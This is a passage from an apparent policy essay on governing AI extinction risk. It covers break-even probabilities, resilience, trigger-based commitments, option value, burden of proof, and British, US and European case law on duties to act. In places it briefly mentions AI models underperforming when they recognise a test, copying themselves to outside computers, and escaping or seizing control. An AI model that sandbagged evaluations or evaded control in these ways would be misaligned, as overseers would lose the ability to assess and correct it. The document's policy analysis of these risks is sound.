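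The test is useful for identifying measures that hardly anyone should oppose, but it would be a bad rule for rejecting all the others. A licensing scheme that costs 10, has everyday benefits of 2, and would be worth 100,000 if the catastrophe were coming fails the test, because it loses 8 when the probability of catastrophe is zero. Yet its expected benefits exceed its cost at any probability above 0.008%. Fire insurance fails the same test, since nobody would buy it for a house that couldn't burn. A government that adopted only measures that pass the test would in effect be acting as though the risk were zero, even if it said it was uncertain.

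Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument against stronger measures in an essay on the drawbacks of extraordinary intervention, which the Berkman Klein Center introduced in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they object that such interventions restrict people because of undemonstrated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. These are good objections to an emergency decree that stops everyone from sharing software. They have less force against an ordinary Act of Parliament that restricts only the few companies building the systems, because Parliament would have followed its normal process and those companies would be directly responsible for an escape. The objection about undemonstrated harm would still apply, but a government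 can't prevent extinction if it acts only after the harm has been demonstrated.

#### The case for resilience

Most of the measures that pass the test at zero make society more resilient to shocks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that such resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". Alignment would be only one part of a broad set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so it would be unwise to rely on every model being well behaved or on keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. Better defences for hospitals and power grids would help no matter who built the attacking model.

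They also think there is time to build these defences. They accept that AI could transform society, but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are testing it. They report that, so far, agents do far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced.

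Slow overall adoption of AI is less reassuring if adoption is fastest where failures would do the most damage. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. Operators make a power network less resilient when they install AI in it before they can guard against those risks.

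The obvious objection to this approach is that resilience can't help after extinction. A society recovers from a cyber attack because engineers survive to restart the power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point in an earlier version of the approach, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species. A summary with the same title by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) divides their resilience measures into four kinds: those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the skills and tools defence requires, those that help however AI develops, and those that assume AI stays under human control. The last kind offers no protection against losing control.

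Some resilience measures make it less likely that a disaster kills everyone, so the reply goes too far if it means that resilience does nothing about extinction. Early detection of a new pathogen gives people time to isolate themselves, and stocked refuges in remote places keep alive the people any recovery would depend on. These measures raise Sienicki and Sienicki's Q, the chance that humanity survives a hazardous process once it has begun. They would work best against a single attack or accident, and much less well against an AI system that kept control of the relevant machinery and went on looking for the people who had escaped.

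Resilience could also fail gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states, companies and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies lose some of their reason to respond when people object. The damage might then become irreversible without any sudden attack. People could survive permanent disempowerment, but the argument undermines the assumption that institutions will notice and correct problems with AI. Reforming those institutions, as Kapoor and colleagues want, would help only if it happened while people still had the power to insist on it.

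Governments should fund resilience under almost any view of AI. But resilience can't replace work on alignment and control, because it offers the least protection in the cases where extinction is most likely.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

A government can decide in advance on measures that are too burdensome to adopt now but would be clearly justified if AI systems could do certain things. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with the policies that should follow. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted at the time that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had helped to pioneer. For example, if a model can copy itself to outside computers in a standard test, a law might bar its developer from releasing it until an inspector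 has confirmed that the safeguards work.

People can agree on such a rule without accepting each other's probabilities, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can show whose estimate is right. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever pass the test expects the rule to impose almost no burden, and someone who expects a model to pass next year gets protection when it is needed.

The hard part is deciding where to set the trigger. Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to be well below the dangerous level of capability. If safeguards take ten months to prepare and capability doubles every five months, as AISI found for hacking tasks, capability will double twice before they are ready, so the trigger should be at most a quarter of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and capability doubles every two and a half months, the trigger should be at most a sixteenth. A government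 that trusts no probability of extinction still needs to forecast how fast capability will grow, but it can measure capability.

A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for one of the best systems then available, which would have made the threshold largely obsolete. They suggest letting a regulator set and update such definitions, since a legislature would have to pass a new Act each time. This would give unelected officials more power over an important industry, so legislators would have to limit what the regulator can change and supervise how it does so.

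The most serious weakness is that the trigger may fail to go off. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability, and a developer that stands to lose from the result has little incentive to test thoroughly. Governments can respond by treating an inconclusive test as though the model had reached the trigger, much as several companies did in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological misuse. This applies the strong precautionary principle on a small scale. Developers have to prove one specific claim, when there is already some reason for concern, and if they fail, they face a required safeguard or a delay instead of a permanent ban.

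### Keeping options open while learning

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a step can't be undone and better information is coming, postponing it can have value, even for someone with no particular aversion to risk. They were writing about development that destroys a natural environment, but the reasoning also applies to extinction.

A hypothetical government can permit a powerful AI system now, refuse it, or wait a year and then decide. If the system is safe, permitting it now is worth 100 and permitting it a year later is worth 90. If it is dangerous, permitting it is worth −1,000. Refusing is worth 0. If the probability that the system is dangerous is p, permitting it now has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. If the government can't learn anything by waiting, it should refuse once p is above about 9%.

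| What a year of research provides | Value of waiting and then permitting the system unless research shows it is dangerous | When waiting is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A test that always reveals danger | 90 − 90p | p above about 1% |
| A test that reveals half of all dangerous systems | 90 − 590p | p between about 2% and 15% |
| Nothing | 90 − 1,090p | Never |

With a perfect test, waiting a year is best at any probability from about 1% up to certainty. The government then doesn't need to know whether the probability is 2% or 60%, so this is the most useful result for anyone who distrusts the estimates. If the test catches only half of the dangerous systems, the range where waiting is best shrinks at both ends, and above 15% the government should refuse outright. If the year brings no information, waiting only delays the benefits.

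Waiting can also fail because of what others do in the meantime. If p is 5% and the test is perfect, permitting the system now is worth 45 and waiting is worth 85.5. But if a reckless rival might use the year to cause the same disaster, waiting is no longer better once that possibility adds more than about 3.7 percentage points to the risk. A government that can't rely on other countries to hold back may therefore do better with a short delay to complete a specific test than with an open-ended one. And if researchers learn about control mainly by building and studying stronger systems, a complete halt stops the learning that was supposed to justify it.

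Winter and Bullock base their strategy on keeping options open, which they call "radical optionality". They would avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare governments to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Companies would report their safety results, auditors would check them, and government testers would build up expertise. The burden on companies can be very light. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government dropped the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock also want federal protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law. California's law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also favours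 policies that increase option value and work across many possible timelines.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on these preparations, because even a 5% chance of a useful result would repay the money many times over. That goes too far, for the same reason that a tiny probability of extinction can't justify unlimited spending. A programme's value still depends on how much it improves the outcome, and the second few hundred good inspectors will add less than the first.

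Winter and Bullock want to delay binding rules because regulation is hard to reverse. An American law of 1992 on home taping was almost obsolete when it passed, because personal computers were about to replace the devices it covered. But developing AI can close off options too. Legislators can repeal a bad law, even if it takes years, but nobody can recall a downloaded model or undo an extinction. Waiting to regulate is different from waiting to build, and Arrow and Fisher's theory gives more support to whichever avoids the irreversible step. Winter and Bullock can answer that a country acting alone doesn't control whether others take that step. That is true, but it concerns rivals rather than the value of waiting.

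Their strategy also depends on the government being ready before dangerous systems arrive. They acknowledge that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers will take years. If dangerous systems arrive in two years and the inspectors are ready in four, the government won't be able to use the option it preserved. Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI progress to take longer than it did, so a government that chooses to prepare should set a date by which its testers and legal powers must be ready, and decide now what it will restrict if they aren't ready by then.

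## Does doing nothing imply that the risk is negligible?

Critics of a government that declines to restrict AI often say that it has judged the risk of extinction negligible, whatever its ministers tell the public. Their argument has this form:

1. A measure is available that would lower the risk.
2. The measure is worth its cost if the risk exceeds a certain level.
3. The government declines the measure.
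4. Therefore the government treats the risk as below that level.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the government adopts every measure that is worth its cost, and governments often fail to do that. Even with that assumption, the argument shows only that the risk is below some level, which may be far from negligible.

### The break-even probability

The level in the second premise is the break-even probability. Let C be the measure's cost, L the loss if everyone dies, p the probability of extinction without the measure, and r the share of that risk the measure would remove. The measure prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth its cost when

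p > C / (r × L)

Suppose the measure costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $2 million, extinction would be a loss of $16 quadrillion, a tenth of which is $1.6 quadrillion. The measure therefore breaks even if the probability of extinction is $100 billion divided by $1.6 quadrillion, or 1 in 16,000. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 60 times higher.

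If the measure removes only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 160, which is above the superforecasters' figure and below the AI experts' 3%. If it removes none of the risk, no probability is high enough to justify it.

Refusing therefore implies only that p × r is below C/L, which is 1 in 160,000 in this example. An official who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% can consistently refuse if they believe the measure removes less than about 1/600 of the risk. An official who accepts Hinton's 10% would have to believe it removes less than 1/16,000, which is much harder to defend for any serious programme.

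A percentage cut in a risk is easily confused with a cut in percentage points. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the reasoning that led his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to leave mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 1% and their work removes a thousandth of it, they would save about 80,000 lives on average, which is still a great many.

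If Britain paid the whole $100 billion and counted only British lives, the break-even probability for a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be about 1 in 140.

Whether a risk is negligible depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An official who put the risk at 0.5% could reasonably decline a measure that breaks even at a risk of 1 in 160 (about 0.6%). But a 0.5% risk means 40 million expected deaths, so declining the measure would not show that the official thought the risk negligible.

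### Other reasons for declining

A government may doubt that the measure works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulated several rules for pacing AI development under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early were the most reliable. Minimum levels for safety research cut the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while rules that delayed development at a late stage did not consistently reduce it. These results come from a model, but they show how someone could think the danger is severe and still vote against a late pause.

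According to The Straits Times, AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is a reason to think the risk is higher and to expect little from a law that only required companies to use those methods, but it is not an argument against slowing down.

A government may also be waiting for better information. The premises leave this out because they compare adopting a measure now with never adopting it. As in the example of waiting a year for a test, delay can be the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, but only if someone is doing the research.

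Other countries' behaviour affects r too. If developers would train the same model abroad, a national ban removes very little of the risk. In the December 2025 debate on AI safety, republished on the site Westminster Brief, the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, went further and called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to follow international protocols. He wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly, which makes sense only if those capabilities can stop a system that another country has failed to control.

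Some governments may be leaving the problem to others. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that predicts extinction, says nearly everyone in power seems to imagine somebody else will solve it. It also cites an unnamed policy adviser who thought, in June 2025, that Congress mostly didn't believe the companies were working on superintelligence. This is weak evidence from people with a strong view, and members of both parties have since proposed laws. But an official who doesn't believe the companies are working on superintelligence has rejected an earlier step in the argument and may never have thought about the probability of extinction.

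Officials may also lack the legal power to act. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of Parliament's human rights committee, told Narayan that three regulators had appeared before the committee and that none could approve or refuse a new AI product. Narayan replied that many of the rules apply only after release, and that AISI does the earlier assessment (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The lack of power explains why a regulator does nothing, but it is a much weaker excuse for a government with a majority in Parliament, which can pass a law creating the power.

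Finally, a government may never have considered the matter. At the same hearing, the MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that a committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" Instead, his department looked for harms that people were experiencing and that existing law didn't cover. That method found a gap in the rules for chatbots, but it can't find one in the protection against extinction, because no one would survive to report the harm.

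### What a government believes, and what it must answer for

To say that a government "treats" the risk as small can mean that its ministers believe the risk is small. Inaction is weak evidence of that belief, because any of the explanations above could lead to inaction.

The claim that doing nothing implies a negligible risk can also mean that the government acts as if the risk were small. This describes behaviour, so it can be true even if ministers are very worried. But the claim has to refer to a particular measure and needs some estimate of its effectiveness, r, because a government that thinks a measure useless will refuse it at any level of risk. The claim is most convincing when a government declines a cheap measure that is within its powers and would work without other countries' cooperation.

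Critics may instead mean that the government is answerable for the result, which doesn't depend on the inference from doing nothing to negligible risk. A minister who never thought about extinction may have more to answer for than one who studied it carefully and made a reasonable mistake.

Britain's record shows why critics should distinguish between these claims. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Bletchley summit had been "a very insular, elite conversation" about "super long-term risk". He welcomed the shift towards harms people were already suffering. By December, Lynch was reporting Narayan's worry about extinction. Britain had no AI bill on either date. If his stated view could change that much without any change in the law, the lack of a bill is a poor guide to what he believed.

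Critics who infer a probability from the measures a government refuses should also infer one from those it adopts. Britain's £15 million (roughly $20 million) for alignment research would make sense at any probability of extinction above about 1 in 800,000, if the government counted everyone's lives and expected the research to remove a thousandth of the risk. This doesn't prove that ministers put the risk above that level, because the spending may have had other motives, such as building up British science.

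Britain's lack of a duty to report serious AI incidents is harder to justify. Suppose such a duty cost $10 million and removed a thousandth of the risk. It would break even if the risk were 1 in 1.6 million. Burnham's own guardrails call for quick reporting, and a domestic rule could serve as a model for the international principles he wants first. On incident reporting, the criticism that Britain acts as if the risk were tiny is persuasive.

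Ministers have also changed the subject. In 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings of existential risk. According to the record on Westminster Brief, Narayan cited existing rules on the use of AI, new powers over chatbots and AISI's work. Only AISI's work is very relevant to a system that escapes during development. Narayan may think the risk is small, or he may have had no policy on it that he was ready to announce.

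As Constantin reported, Trump said outright that he had no concerns about extinction, so there is no need to infer his belief from his policy. The policy alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a president who took the danger seriously could make the same argument about China.

Other officials acknowledge the danger without estimating its probability. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister in the House of Lords, was asked what assessment the government had made of the risks from superintelligent AI. She cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" but said that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". In March 2026 Narayan said that "many experts" took loss of control seriously, which does not show what his department thought. The Prime Minister's Office also gave no probability when it announced Burnham's guardrails.

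An official can decline to estimate the risk without treating it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that an honest official has no estimate to give. But the official can still say what would change the decision, for instance that licensing would be worthwhile if the risk were above 1%. That threshold comes from the costs and expected effects of licensing, so the official can defend it without knowing whether the true risk is 0.01% or 20%.

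### Acts and omissions

A defender of inaction might say that failing to prevent a disaster is less bad than causing one. Most people accept something like this in private life. Poisoning a stranger, for example, is worse than failing to pay for a stranger's medicine. On this view, AI companies would cause the disaster, and governments would only fail to prevent it.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in a 2005 article about capital punishment that this distinction doesn't suit governments. A state always chooses among policies, and leaving an activity legal is one of them. Price likewise treats doing nothing as an option that officials have to compare with the others, using whatever rough probabilities they have.

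A government isn't necessarily to blame for everything it leaves undone. Every government could save more lives than it does. People usually blame someone for failing to act when they knew about the danger, could have done something about it, and had the job of doing so. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is much more to blame than a tourist who can't swim.

Governments have known about the warnings since at least the Bletchley summit, and protecting the public is their job. The United States and China could regulate most of the leading developers directly. Britain has less power over them, though Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

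Some governments also promote the industry, so they can't claim to be bystanders. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain was using public money, computing power and government contracts to support British AI companies. His examples were mostly in chips, science and self-driving vehicles, so this support probably adds little to the risk of extinction.

Anyone who rejects the distinction between acts and omissions must hold a government responsible both for deaths it fails to prevent and for the deaths of patients whose treatment was delayed by its rules. The deaths caused by delay belong in C, the cost of the measure.

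### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, argues that the burden should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, doctors should test anyone whose risk is above 1%.

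Wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be the worst error, so Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the concern aside must meet an extremely high standard. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison is shaky, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and it is unclear what would count as one flight in AI development.

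Price's principle is a persuasive reason to investigate the risk, because investigating is cheap. It doesn't show that a government must adopt expensive restrictions, because the break-even probability rises with the cost. The formula already includes the size of the loss, so an official who lowers the threshold because 8 billion lives are at stake, and then demands extra proof from sceptics for the same reason, counts those lives twice.

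The legal scholar John McGinnis puts the burden of proof on those who want regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, quotes him as finding "an overwhelming case against" regulating it now for existential risks. He argues that AI's benefits are certain, while there is "no consensus" that the danger exists. The lack of consensus is a weak reason not to regulate, since a measure that breaks even at a 1 in 160 risk of disaster can be worthwhile even if most experts don't expect one.

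McGinnis's point about lost benefits is stronger. Suppose regulation cost the world $10 trillion in lost progress. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would break even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 160. If it removed only a thousandth, the probability would have to be above 62%. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that even Sunstein supports "a large margin of safety" when nobody can determine the probability of a catastrophe. But Sunstein's rule also depends on cost, so McGinnis could accept it and still reject a particular law.

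The burden can also be placed on whoever has more information. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that several proposals would make developers demonstrate compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do. The paper proves that regulators can design workable schemes of this kind for some rules but not for others.

This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the state must justify restricting people. For example, the state had to justify requiring driving licences, but each learner still has to show that he or she can drive. Similarly, a government could be required to justify a safety standard publicly before companies had to show that their models met it.

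### "No evidence of risk" and "evidence of no risk"

Officials sometimes treat a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence against it. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047 from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. They acknowledged that the risks might justify a precaution, then added, "But current evidence suggests otherwise." A lack of evidence counts against a danger only if researchers have looked for it in a way that would probably have found it.

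A clean result is more reassuring when the test catches a larger share of dangerous systems. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the test never flags a safe one. If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 10%, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%. AISI's doubts about whether today's methods will work on stronger systems are therefore also a reason not to take much comfort from a lack of alarming results.

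The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine safe missions were equally uninformative. NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was a 91% chance of nine safe missions in a row, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

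Official reassurance can also rest on bad reasoning. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, examines the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Kent believes that the American government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of a review whose discussions of risk were "gravely flawed". Public assurances that the risk was negligible relied heavily on the same review. Kent thought its authors later revised it adequately, but as far as he knew the laboratory never sought a new authorisation. The collider then did no harm, but that doesn't make the original argument sound, just as *Challenger*'s nine safe missions didn't make the shuttle safe.

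### What a government could publish

A government that wants to show it hasn't simply judged the risk negligible could explain why it declined each important measure. The explanation should be specific enough for others to check.

| Reason for declining a measure | What the government could publish | What would undermine the reason |
|---|---|---|
| It wouldn't work | The share of the risk it would remove, with the evidence | The government funds no search for something better |
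| It costs too much | The cost, including lost benefits, and the break-even probability | The government also declines much cheaper measures |
| Better information is coming | The result it is waiting for, a deadline, and what it will do in each case | The deadline passes and nothing changes |
| Other countries must act too | The agreement it wants and its plan if talks fail | It stays out of agreements that match its own aims |
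| It lacks the legal power | The missing power and a draft bill to create it | It has the votes but never introduces the bill |
| Nobody has considered the measure | A date for a review, and then the findings | The review never appears |

On 30 November 2026, Burnham had AISI publish its letter to him about the growing risks. The public could then read some of the technical advice, but not the government's reasons for thinking that the advice called for international principles instead of a bill. Some of those reasons may involve secrets about hacking or weapons, which ministers could share privately with a parliamentary committee.

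Officials often know r no better than they know p, but they can publish a range. If a $100 billion measure might remove anything from a thousandth to a tenth of the risk, its break-even probability lies between 1 in 160 and 1 in 16,000. A minister who thinks the risk is at least 1% should adopt the measure wherever r falls in that range. A minister who thinks the risk is about 1 in 1,000 should adopt the measure only if it removes at least 1 part in 160 of the risk, and could fund research to find out whether it does.

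## Can the law oblige a government to act or to give its reasons?

Courts can sometimes make a government explain why it hasn't acted, or hold it responsible for failing to protect people's lives. No court has applied either duty to the risk of extinction from AI. The duty to give reasons usually depends on a statute that already covers the danger, and neither Britain nor the United States has such a national statute for frontier AI. The duty to protect life, in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, is broader. Lawyers could plausibly argue that it requires governments to investigate the risk, but would find it much harder to argue that it requires a ban.

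### Lawful reasons for refusing

In 1999 a group of private organisations asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit emissions of four greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contributes to pollution which may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA refused, arguing that the Act gave it no power over global climate change and that regulating would be unwise even if it had the power. It said that the link between the gases and global warming was not unequivocally established, that vehicle standards would be a piecemeal response, and that they might make it harder for the president to persuade developing countries to cut emissions.

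Massachusetts and other states joined the challenge, and in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. The majority held that greenhouse gases were plainly air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the EPA had the power to regulate them. It dismissed the EPA's other arguments as a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate" because they had no bearing on whether the gases endangered people, the question Congress had told the EPA to answer. Uncertainty could excuse the EPA only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and then the EPA had to say so.

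The majority did not order the EPA to regulate, and left open whether the agency had to make a finding of danger at all and whether policy concerns could influence what it did after making one. The EPA made the finding in 2009. Justice Antonin Scalia (2007) objected that the majority had left profound uncertainty as the only ground for delay, "with no basis in text or precedent". He was willing to assume that an agency had to decide if it had no reasonable basis for waiting, so he and the majority differed mainly over which reasons for waiting were reasonable.

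The EPA's argument about negotiations failed because Congress had already told the agency which question to decide. Andy Burnham gives a similar reason for having no AI bill, that international principles should come first, but no British Act tells a minister to decide whether frontier AI endangers the public. Similarly, anyone can petition an American agency for a rule on AI, but the agency can usually reply that Congress never gave it the job. Congress could change that by requiring an official to set standards for any AI model that may reasonably be expected to endanger the public. Doubts about the probability of extinction would then be a lawful excuse only if they prevented a reasoned judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, might say the doubts do prevent one.

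A challenger would also need standing, the right to bring the case, which requires an actual or imminent injury. Massachusetts owned coastal land that the rising sea had already begun to cover. The majority held that the state could sue even though the harm was widely shared and American rules alone might not reverse global warming. That holding would help someone suing over extinction risk from AI, but they still could not show a judge damage that had already begun, as Massachusetts could.

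#### Later rulings

The Supreme Court has not overruled *Massachusetts*, but later decisions have made it harder to rely on. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political significance. An agency that stretched an old consumer-protection law to license frontier AI would probably fail that test. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *United States v. Texas* (2023) made it harder for states to sue over the federal government's failure to enforce the law.

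Lower courts have also accepted reasons for delay under differently worded laws. In 2014 a federal appeals court let the EPA decline to start regulating coal mines because the agency had limited resources and more urgent work. An agency with a looser mandate over AI could give the same reasons.

On 12 February 2026, the EPA withdrew the finding that followed *Massachusetts*, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). Health and environmental groups have challenged the withdrawal, and no court had made a final decision by early December. If the EPA wins on the ground that the Act does not cover global climate change, the 2007 ruling will have little practical effect left.

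### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including Britain but not the United States or China. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as requiring governments to take some steps to protect life, as well as not to kill people unlawfully.

*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, then shot the boy and his father, killing the father. The Court held that the authorities breach Article 2 if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and found that the police had not breached Article 2.

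This test fits extinction poorly because it was designed for threats to particular people and requires the risk to be immediate. The required probability may be less of an obstacle. In *Rabone* (2012), the UK Supreme Court applied the test to a hospital that let a suicidal patient go home. An expert had put the risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left, rising afterwards, and the judges held that this risk was real, meaning more than remote or fanciful. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% for extinction from AI is higher, but it covers a decade instead of a few days, and no one can base such an estimate on experience with earlier cases, as a psychiatrist can.

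*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) fits better. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people living in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. The Court ruled that a government must have a legal framework that effectively deters threats to life from dangerous activities, whether public or private. The rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and must require those responsible to take practical precautions. This duty protects the public generally, so a claimant does not have to show that the authorities knew which people would die.

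#### Uncertain and slow threats

For decades, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burned waste in part of Campania, in southern Italy, where about 2.9 million people live. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court found that Italy had breached Article 2 by failing to deal with the pollution. Residents did not have to prove that it had caused a particular person's illness. The Court held that scientific uncertainty about the exact effects on an individual did not remove the duty to protect, because investigating and assessing the risk was a central part of that duty. It gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public source of information.

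This is close to the precautionary principle, but the uncertainty was narrower than it is with AI. Everyone knew that the waste was there and that such pollutants could cause cancer, whereas people disagree about whether anyone will build the dangerous AI system.

*KlimaSeniors v. Switzerland* (2024), brought by an association of more than 2,000 older women and four individuals, concerned deaths from heatwaves made worse by climate change. The Court found that Switzerland had failed to set and meet adequate limits on emissions. But it based this finding on Article 8, the right to private and family life, and left open whether Article 2 applied. It said Article 2 would apply only if the threat to life was serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and close enough in time and place to the person complaining.

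Two parts of the ruling would help someone suing a government over AI. Switzerland could not excuse itself because other countries emit far more. The claimants also had to prove only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that Swiss action would have prevented it. A British government that declined to act because most frontier models come from abroad might therefore still have to explain why it had not regulated the work done in London.

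The claimant would also have difficulty meeting the rules on who may sue. The Court rejected the four women's own claims because individuals must show particularly intense exposure and a pressing need for protection. Extinction threatens everyone equally, so hardly anyone could meet that test. The Court let the association sue because of special features of climate change, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it declined to do the same for associations complaining about waste.

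#### Extending these cases to AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have an international duty to regulate AI, but this is a legal argument, not a ruling. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for international red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The speech carries political weight but creates no legal duty.

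A claimant could easily show that ministers knew about the danger, because AISI's letter to Burnham warned them much as the experts had warned about the rubbish tip. The claimant could also argue, relying on *Öneryıldız*, that Britain lets companies carry out a dangerous activity without licensing or compulsory supervision. The government would reply that the danger is neither ascertainable nor close in time, and that the science is far less settled than it was in *KlimaSeniors*. On present evidence, a claim demanding a ban would probably fail. A claim that the government had failed to investigate would be stronger, because under *Cannavacciuolo* the duty includes investigating when the effects are uncertain. But Britain could point to AISI's testing and research, so the dispute would be about whether voluntary access is enough.

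A claim based on a smaller disaster would be easier to bring. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's systems and patients died, their families would be identifiable victims and could prove the cause. A ruling in their favour might compel the government to supervise AI in ways that would also reduce extinction risk, without any judge having to estimate the chance of extinction.

A British court has little power to make the government introduce a bill. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a public authority can breach Convention rights by failing to act, but the Act does not count a failure to introduce legislation. A claimant could still go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where that exclusion does not apply, but this would be slow. The Swiss women who challenged their government's climate policy first petitioned it in 2016 and won in 2024, after which the Swiss parliament declared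 that the country had already done enough.

### Parliament's human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked witnesses about extinction and the right to life. Its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records Sir Desmond Swayne asking two American professors to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered eleven and said the only protection was not to build it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI's effects on work, chose four or five, but told the committee not to let that "discourage you from listening to the 11s".

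Mollick and Yampolskiy agreed that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Mollick wanted officials to watch for new harms and respond quickly, because trying to anticipate them all could make matters worse. Yampolskiy wanted bans and monitoring like those for weapons of mass destruction. Mollick was thinking mainly about work, education and mental health, where governments can learn from early mistakes. His advice is much less useful for preventing extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

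In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw no reason to change AISI's design, because no other body in the world had comparable access to models before release. He promised to keep under review whether to give AISI a statutory basis. His answer shows that voluntary access was working, but not what AISI could do if a company withdrew it.

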